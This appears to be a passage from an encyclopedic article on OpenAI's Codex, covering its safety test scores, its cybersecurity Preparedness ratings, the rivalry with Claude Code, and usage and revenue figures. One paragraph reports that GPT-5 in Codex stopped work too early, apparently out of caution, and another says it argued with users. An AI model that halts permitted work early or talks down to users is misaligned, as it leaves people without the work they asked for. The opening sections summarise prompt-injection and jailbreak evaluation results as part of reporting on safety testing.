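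The injection score was unchanged, but the agent was by then reading more untrusted text. OpenAI acknowledged that web search and network access had increased the opportunities for attack, but it gave the same examples from the test as in May. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) later described GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol.

For ordinary chat requests, OpenAI switched to a harder test because models had come close to the maximum score on the old one. In OpenAI's table, GPT-5-Codex scored higher than o3 in ten of eleven categories, in some by a wide margin, but lower in the category for sexual content involving minors (0.945 against 0.957). The lower score contradicts OpenAI's statement that GPT-5-Codex did better than o3 on "all baseline safety evals". GPT-5-Codex also scored slightly lower than o3 in one of the four jailbreak categories (0.993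 against 0.995).

GPT-5-Codex scored lower than GPT-5's reasoning model in four of the 11 chat categories, which OpenAI attributed to "natural noise". Noise could also explain the small deficits against o3, but OpenAI gave no sample sizes or margins of error, so readers cannot check. These results matter less for a coding tool than the malware and injection tests do. In its December 2025 addendum, OpenAI wrote that it did not think such chat tests reflected the real-world risk from a coding model.

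### Preparedness ratings

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers capabilities that could contribute to severe harm. The *o3 and o4-mini system card* lists three tracked categories: biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews evidence on whether a model has reached the High level, which triggers extra safeguards.

The group placed codex-1 below High in all three categories. The May addendum bases this on the model's similarity to o3, which OpenAI had tested directly and also placed below High. The two models' close SWE-bench scores are reasonable indirect evidence of that similarity. But fixing bugs in Python projects does not directly test whether a model can attack a network or help with a biological weapon, and the addendum reports no separate codex-1 results for those abilities.

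OpenAI treated GPT-5-Codex as High in biology and chemistry, as it had GPT-5, and applied the same safeguards. In cybersecurity, it reported "significant improvement" in two kinds of test but kept the model below High. In capture-the-flag exercises, a model has to exploit a flaw in a system to find hidden text. In cyber range exercises, it has to carry out a multi-step attack on a simulated network. The addendum gives no figures for either, so outsiders cannot tell how close GPT-5-Codex came to the High threshold. Although it kept the model below that threshold, OpenAI added monitoring and published guidance on running the agent securely.

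In December 2025 OpenAI rated GPT-5.2-Codex below High in cybersecurity as well, but expected models to cross the threshold soon. Seven weeks later, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model it treated as High. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) defines a model as High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. It could do this by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice.

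OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could do either. It applied the rating as a precaution because the model was the first to pass OpenAI's thresholds on all three of its main cybersecurity tests. The model completed 12 of 15 cyber range scenarios, compared with 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex. A scenario counted as completed if the model succeeded at least once in 16 attempts. The two models performed equally well on capture-the-flag exercises. On CVE-Bench, which tests how consistently a model can exploit flaws in web applications, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% and GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the gap is about three of 102 runs.

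In tests by Irregular, an outside security lab, GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 86% of runs on simulated network attacks, up from 68% for GPT-5.2-Codex, but did slightly worse at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities (72%, down from 75%). It solved none of the challenges in a test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks. These results support OpenAI's description of the rating as precautionary.

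Under the new rating, any logged-in user could use the model's advanced cybersecurity abilities at first, but people who often made high-risk requests had to verify their identity to keep them. OpenAI could also send some of those requests to a less capable model.

In September 2026, the general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra became the first OpenAI model to reach Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI had assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High, the level below. A model can meet the Critical threshold by finding previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and building working attacks on them without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that both GPT-6.2 models, released on November 17, are at Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry. GPT-6.2 Astra is also High in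 AI self-improvement, while GPT-6.2 Sol remains below that level.

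## Adoption and the competition with Claude Code

### Why OpenAI came second

Anthropic released Claude Code as a research preview in February 2025, less than two months before Codex CLI. OpenAI had published a code model four years earlier, but that model could not run the code it wrote. An agent has to notice its own mistakes and correct them over many steps. OpenAI's models became much better at this once it introduced reasoning models, starting with o1-preview in September 2024.

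Dan Shipper, who runs the media company Every, interviewed six people who had worked on Codex. According to 机器之心's *Tibo的Codex翻盘记* (2026), a Chinese account of those interviews, several teams at OpenAI were working on coding agents by late 2024. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the open question was whether an agent should work in the terminal, in the code editor or on its own computer in the cloud. OpenAI gradually merged the teams into a group that included Embiricos and Thibault Sottiaux, an engineer who had been building agents since December 2024 to speed up OpenAI's own research.

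The group had a terminal prototype but dropped it after a month. OpenAI wanted an agent that would keep working after its user closed the laptop, so the team built Codex cloud in about seven weeks. OpenAI released Codex CLI in the meantime, but according to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI Codex周活跃用户5个月从60万猛增至500万，逆袭AI Agent赛道* (2026), the company treated Codex as a research project at first, gave it far fewer resources than ChatGPT and supported Windows poorly.

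Codex cloud did well inside OpenAI but poorly outside it. Developers had to spend hours recreating their software, permissions and settings in the cloud, and even a follow-up question started a new cloud computer. OpenAI's engineers shared a standard setup, so the team had not run into this problem. Embiricos later said the model had also not been smart enough. Mia Glaese, a researcher on the team, said the team had failed to go where the users were, on their laptops.

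That summer the team's engineering manager left for Cursor, a rival. In July, OpenAI's reported $3 billion purchase of Windsurf, the maker of an AI code editor, fell through. Sottiaux took over the team and concentrated on software that runs on the user's own machine. Some of that work had already begun. *Codex CLI at One Year* (Vaughan, 2026) dates the decision to rewrite Codex CLI in the programming language Rust to late May. The rewrite was meant to make the program easier to install, reduce its memory use and give it direct access to the operating system's sandbox. Sottiaux's team also separated the agent from the terminal display, so that the same core could run in editors, a desktop app and ChatGPT.

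A team led by Michelle Pokrass worked to improve GPT-5 at everyday programming. Its members sat beside programmers, watched where the model went wrong and turned the errors into training tasks. OpenAI released the Codex editor extension after GPT-5, and use of the extension grew more than tenfold by October.

### The two products in 2025

Claude Code worked in the terminal with the files and tools on the developer's machine, and the developer could interrupt it at any time. Codex cloud took more preparation and gave less control during a task, but it could run several jobs at once. By September, OpenAI offered both ways of working, having rebuilt Codex CLI and released an editor extension.

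Codex CLI was open source, unlike Claude Code. A week before Codex CLI came out, the software engineer U-Zyn Chua had tried to see how Claude Code worked and found that its code had been made deliberately hard to read. Chua expected Codex to improve faster than its competitors because outsiders could work on it.

The models also behaved differently. Every had early access to GPT-5 and found it fast and clever in Codex, but too quick to stop, seemingly to avoid going beyond what the user had allowed. By then Every's staff were giving Claude Code whole features to build with Anthropic's Opus 4 and leaving it alone until it finished. Shipper told Embiricos that GPT-5 seemed timid by comparison, though he later said that most engineers at the time wanted a cautious collaborator. Engineers who read every changed line have good reason to prefer an agent that stops early, but this caution is less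 useful to those who no longer read the code and mainly want the agent to finish.

### Developers who switched

Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Is Catching Up To Anthropic in AI Coding* that the rebuilt Codex was catching up with Claude Code in use among developers, and that developers approved 74.3% of the code it wrote. Such approval rates have the same weakness as the merge rates on GitHub.

The gains did not last everywhere. In January 2026, Every asked roughly 20 startup founders at a dinner which AI tools they used daily. Almost all the programmers named Claude Code with Anthropic's newer model, Opus 4.5, and only one preferred Codex. Every's *OpenAI Has Some Catching Up to Do* (2026) estimated that a month earlier the answers would have been divided among Claude Code, Codex CLI and Cursor running GPT-5.1. The article's writer still used Codex for complex, detailed projects, and had hit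 its usage limit that morning.

Fidji Simo, one of OpenAI's top executives, told staff that Anthropic's gains should be a "wake-up call" and that the company could not let "side quests" distract it, according to Quartz's *OpenAI's top executives are shifting focus toward coding and enterprise*. OpenAI had been spreading its effort across a video generator, a web browser, hardware and shopping features.

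Every's staff then switched from Claude Code to Codex. The day after GPT-5.5 came out in the spring, Shipper said that Codex had been "trash" three to six months before, according to Every's *Transcript: 'Why We Switched From Claude Code to Codex'*. Shipper complained that OpenAI had built it for senior engineers, and that it had argued with users and made them feel stupid. By May 6, Every's *OpenAI Flips the Script* (2026) put Codex ahead of Claude Code in functionality, "at least for now".

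Every is one small company that tests OpenAI's models before release, and it described its dinner guests as a narrow slice of the market. But its changes of mind show how easy it can be to switch. When Codex CLI came out, Chua wrote one file of project instructions and linked it to the file names that four coding tools used. A developer with this setup can try a competitor's new model the day it appears.

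### From programmers to office workers

Anthropic's Claude Code and its sister product Cowork were also the first agents to attract large numbers of people who do not program, according to Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026). Sottiaux saw the same opportunity, because an agent that writes code can use that code to operate other software. For example, it can process a spreadsheet or build a financial model from data in several documents. Sottiaux told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI could bring coding agents to "billions of users" if it could make this safe for non-technical users.

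OpenAI launched a desktop app for Codex on February 2, 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI launches Codex app to bring its coding models*). The app had no code editor, so users had to ask the agent to change a line. Andrew Ambrosino, who helped build it, reasoned that an editor would make users expect undo, search and the usual shortcuts, and that Codex could not win with a poor one. Some colleagues complained about having to write a prompt to replace one sentence. In April OpenAI let Codex operate other programs on the user's computer, and in June it added plugins for particular office jobs.

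By June 2, knowledge workers made up about 20% of Codex's more than 5 million weekly users, and their number was growing more than three times as fast as that of developers, according to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026). OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* reports that the number of weekly Codex users at business customers had grown 108-fold in legal work, 41-fold in sales and fivefold in engineering since February.

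*The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), a study by OpenAI with researchers from Columbia, Duke and the University of Pennsylvania, found that the number of non-developer users had grown 137-fold among individuals and 189-fold in outside organizations since August 2025. Such multiples depend on how small the starting number was. Twenty percent of 5 million is about a million people, and if that group had grown at those rates, it would have started with only about 5,000 to 7,000. This is a rough estimate, because the two sources define the groups differently. The study also found that developers still dominated use outside OpenAI.

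### Use inside OpenAI

Nearly 98% of OpenAI's employees used Codex by June 2026, up from about 40% in August 2025 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents*). Constantin points out that all the figures come from OpenAI, which sells Codex.

Codex also produced 99.8% of the output tokens that OpenAI's staff generated each week with Codex and ChatGPT. For the average employee, the share was just over 85%. The figures differ because heavy users count for more in the total. Suppose one engineer generates 10 million tokens, all in Codex, and a colleague generates 10,000, of which 70% are in Codex. Their average share is 85%, but Codex accounts for 99.97% of their combined tokens.

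Measuring usage in tokens also inflates an agent's share. A chatbot may answer a question in a few hundred tokens, while an agent writes commands and code at every step of a long task. An employee could therefore ask ChatGPT most of their questions and still generate most of their tokens in Codex.

Virtualization Review (2026) quotes the study's caveat that OpenAI is "not representative of the typical organization today". OpenAI's employees know the newest models well, pay little or nothing for extra use and get plenty of training and encouragement. The internal figures are better evidence of heavy use by employees with these advantages than of future heavy use at other companies.

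### The merger into ChatGPT

On July 9, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and merged the separate Codex app into ChatGPT's desktop app. It also introduced ChatGPT Work, an agent for office tasks, and began retiring its Atlas browser, according to 董静, in *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万*. Technically, the Codex desktop app became the new ChatGPT app, and its system identifier on a Mac was still Codex in October.

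OpenAI intended Codex for programming and ChatGPT Work for research, documents and other office tasks, but both could read files, use tools and carry out long jobs. This left users asking which one to open, according to 字母榜's *每天增长100万用户，Codex总算扬眉吐气了* (2026).

Within 48 hours traffic reached about twice its previous peak. OpenAI cut the context window from 372,000 tokens to 272,000, because the larger one had caused unexpected charges. At the same time it suspended the five-hour usage limits on its Plus, Business and Pro plans and reset everyone's allowance as the user count passed new milestones. Hours after OpenAI announced 7 million users, Anthropic raised Claude Code's weekly limits by 50% and extended a promotional price for its model Claude Fable 5. Some of July's growth may therefore have come from temporary offers.

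### What the user figures count

OpenAI staff announced most of the later milestones on X. 虎嗅网's *OpenAI Codex活跃用户破2000万，Claude Code增速放缓* (2026) reported the August figure, and IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026) reported the figure from OpenAI's developer day in September. The February figure comes from the notes to an Every podcast.

| Date in 2026 | Users | What the figure counts | Source |
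|---|---|---|---|
| Start of year | about 600,000 | Codex, weekly | 虎嗅网 |
| February | over 1 million | Codex, weekly | Every |
| April | 3 million | Codex, weekly | Vaughan |
| June 2 | over 5 million | Codex, weekly | OpenAI |
| July 16 | over 9 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work, period not stated | 字母榜 |
| August 21 | 20 million | announced as Codex, weekly | 虎嗅网 |
| End of September | over 35 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work, weekly | IT之家 |
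| October | over 40 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work, weekly | 机器之心 |

The figures up to June are for one product and are reasonably comparable. According to the podcast notes, usage had also grown fivefold since January. That cannot refer to weekly users if Codex already had 600,000 at the start of the year, because five times that is 3 million, which it reached only in April. It may refer to tasks or tokens.

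From July the count includes people who use ChatGPT Work and may never work with code. OpenAI did not explain in July what counted as active use, or how many of the new users had only tried a new button in ChatGPT. Sottiaux announced the 20 million in August as Codex users, but internal data obtained by CNBC showed about the same number for OpenAI's coding and work agents together, so the August figure probably combines them too.

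The combined count of Codex and ChatGPT Work users is a poor measure of coding use because ChatGPT is so large, with over 1.2 billion weekly users in September. If 3% of them opened ChatGPT Work in a given week, the combined count would reach 40 million even if the number of developers using Codex had stayed at its June level of roughly 4 million. Coding use probably did grow after June, but the combined figures don't show by how much.

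The best comparison with Claude Code therefore comes from before the merger. In the first quarter of 2026, Codex had less than a quarter as many weekly users as Claude Code. By June the two were about level, according to *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026), though its figure for Claude Code is an outside estimate. The tracking firm TickerTrends later estimated that Codex grew 20.8% and Claude Code 5.2% over the four weeks to August 10. Traffic trackers are weaker evidence than company counts, and the merger had just changed how people reached Codex.

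### Revenue and the position in late 2026

Claude Code's annualized revenue (its current rate projected over a full year) was about $2.5 billion in February 2026. It passed $6 billion by the end of March, $10 billion by the end of April and $14 billion in June. If Claude Code had about 5 million weekly users in June, its annualized revenue per user was roughly $2,800, or about $230 a month. That is a lot for an individual subscription, which suggests that businesses and very heavy users supplied much of the money, or that the user estimate is too low.

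Codex is harder to assess because OpenAI sells it as part of ChatGPT subscriptions. In August, 虎嗅网 found no public data on how many Codex users had become high-paying business customers. OpenAI's annualized revenue from business customers had grown by about 50% since the start of the quarter, compared with 35% for the whole company, but the business figure includes products other than Codex. At the end of July, Anthropic's company-wide annualized revenue was $65 billion, compared with just over $40 billion for OpenAI. Anthropic's second-quarter revenue was $11.6 billion, and OpenAI's was $6.7 billion.

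Claude Code was also the leading coding agent in Stack Overflow's 2026 survey of more than 30,000 developers, at 66%, followed by GitHub Copilot at 59%, according to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a paper from November. Codex was not in the top two, although the survey may have missed some of its growth that year. By October, Codex had become central to OpenAI's business. Sottiaux, who had taken over a struggling team the summer before, now ran ChatGPT and the API as well.
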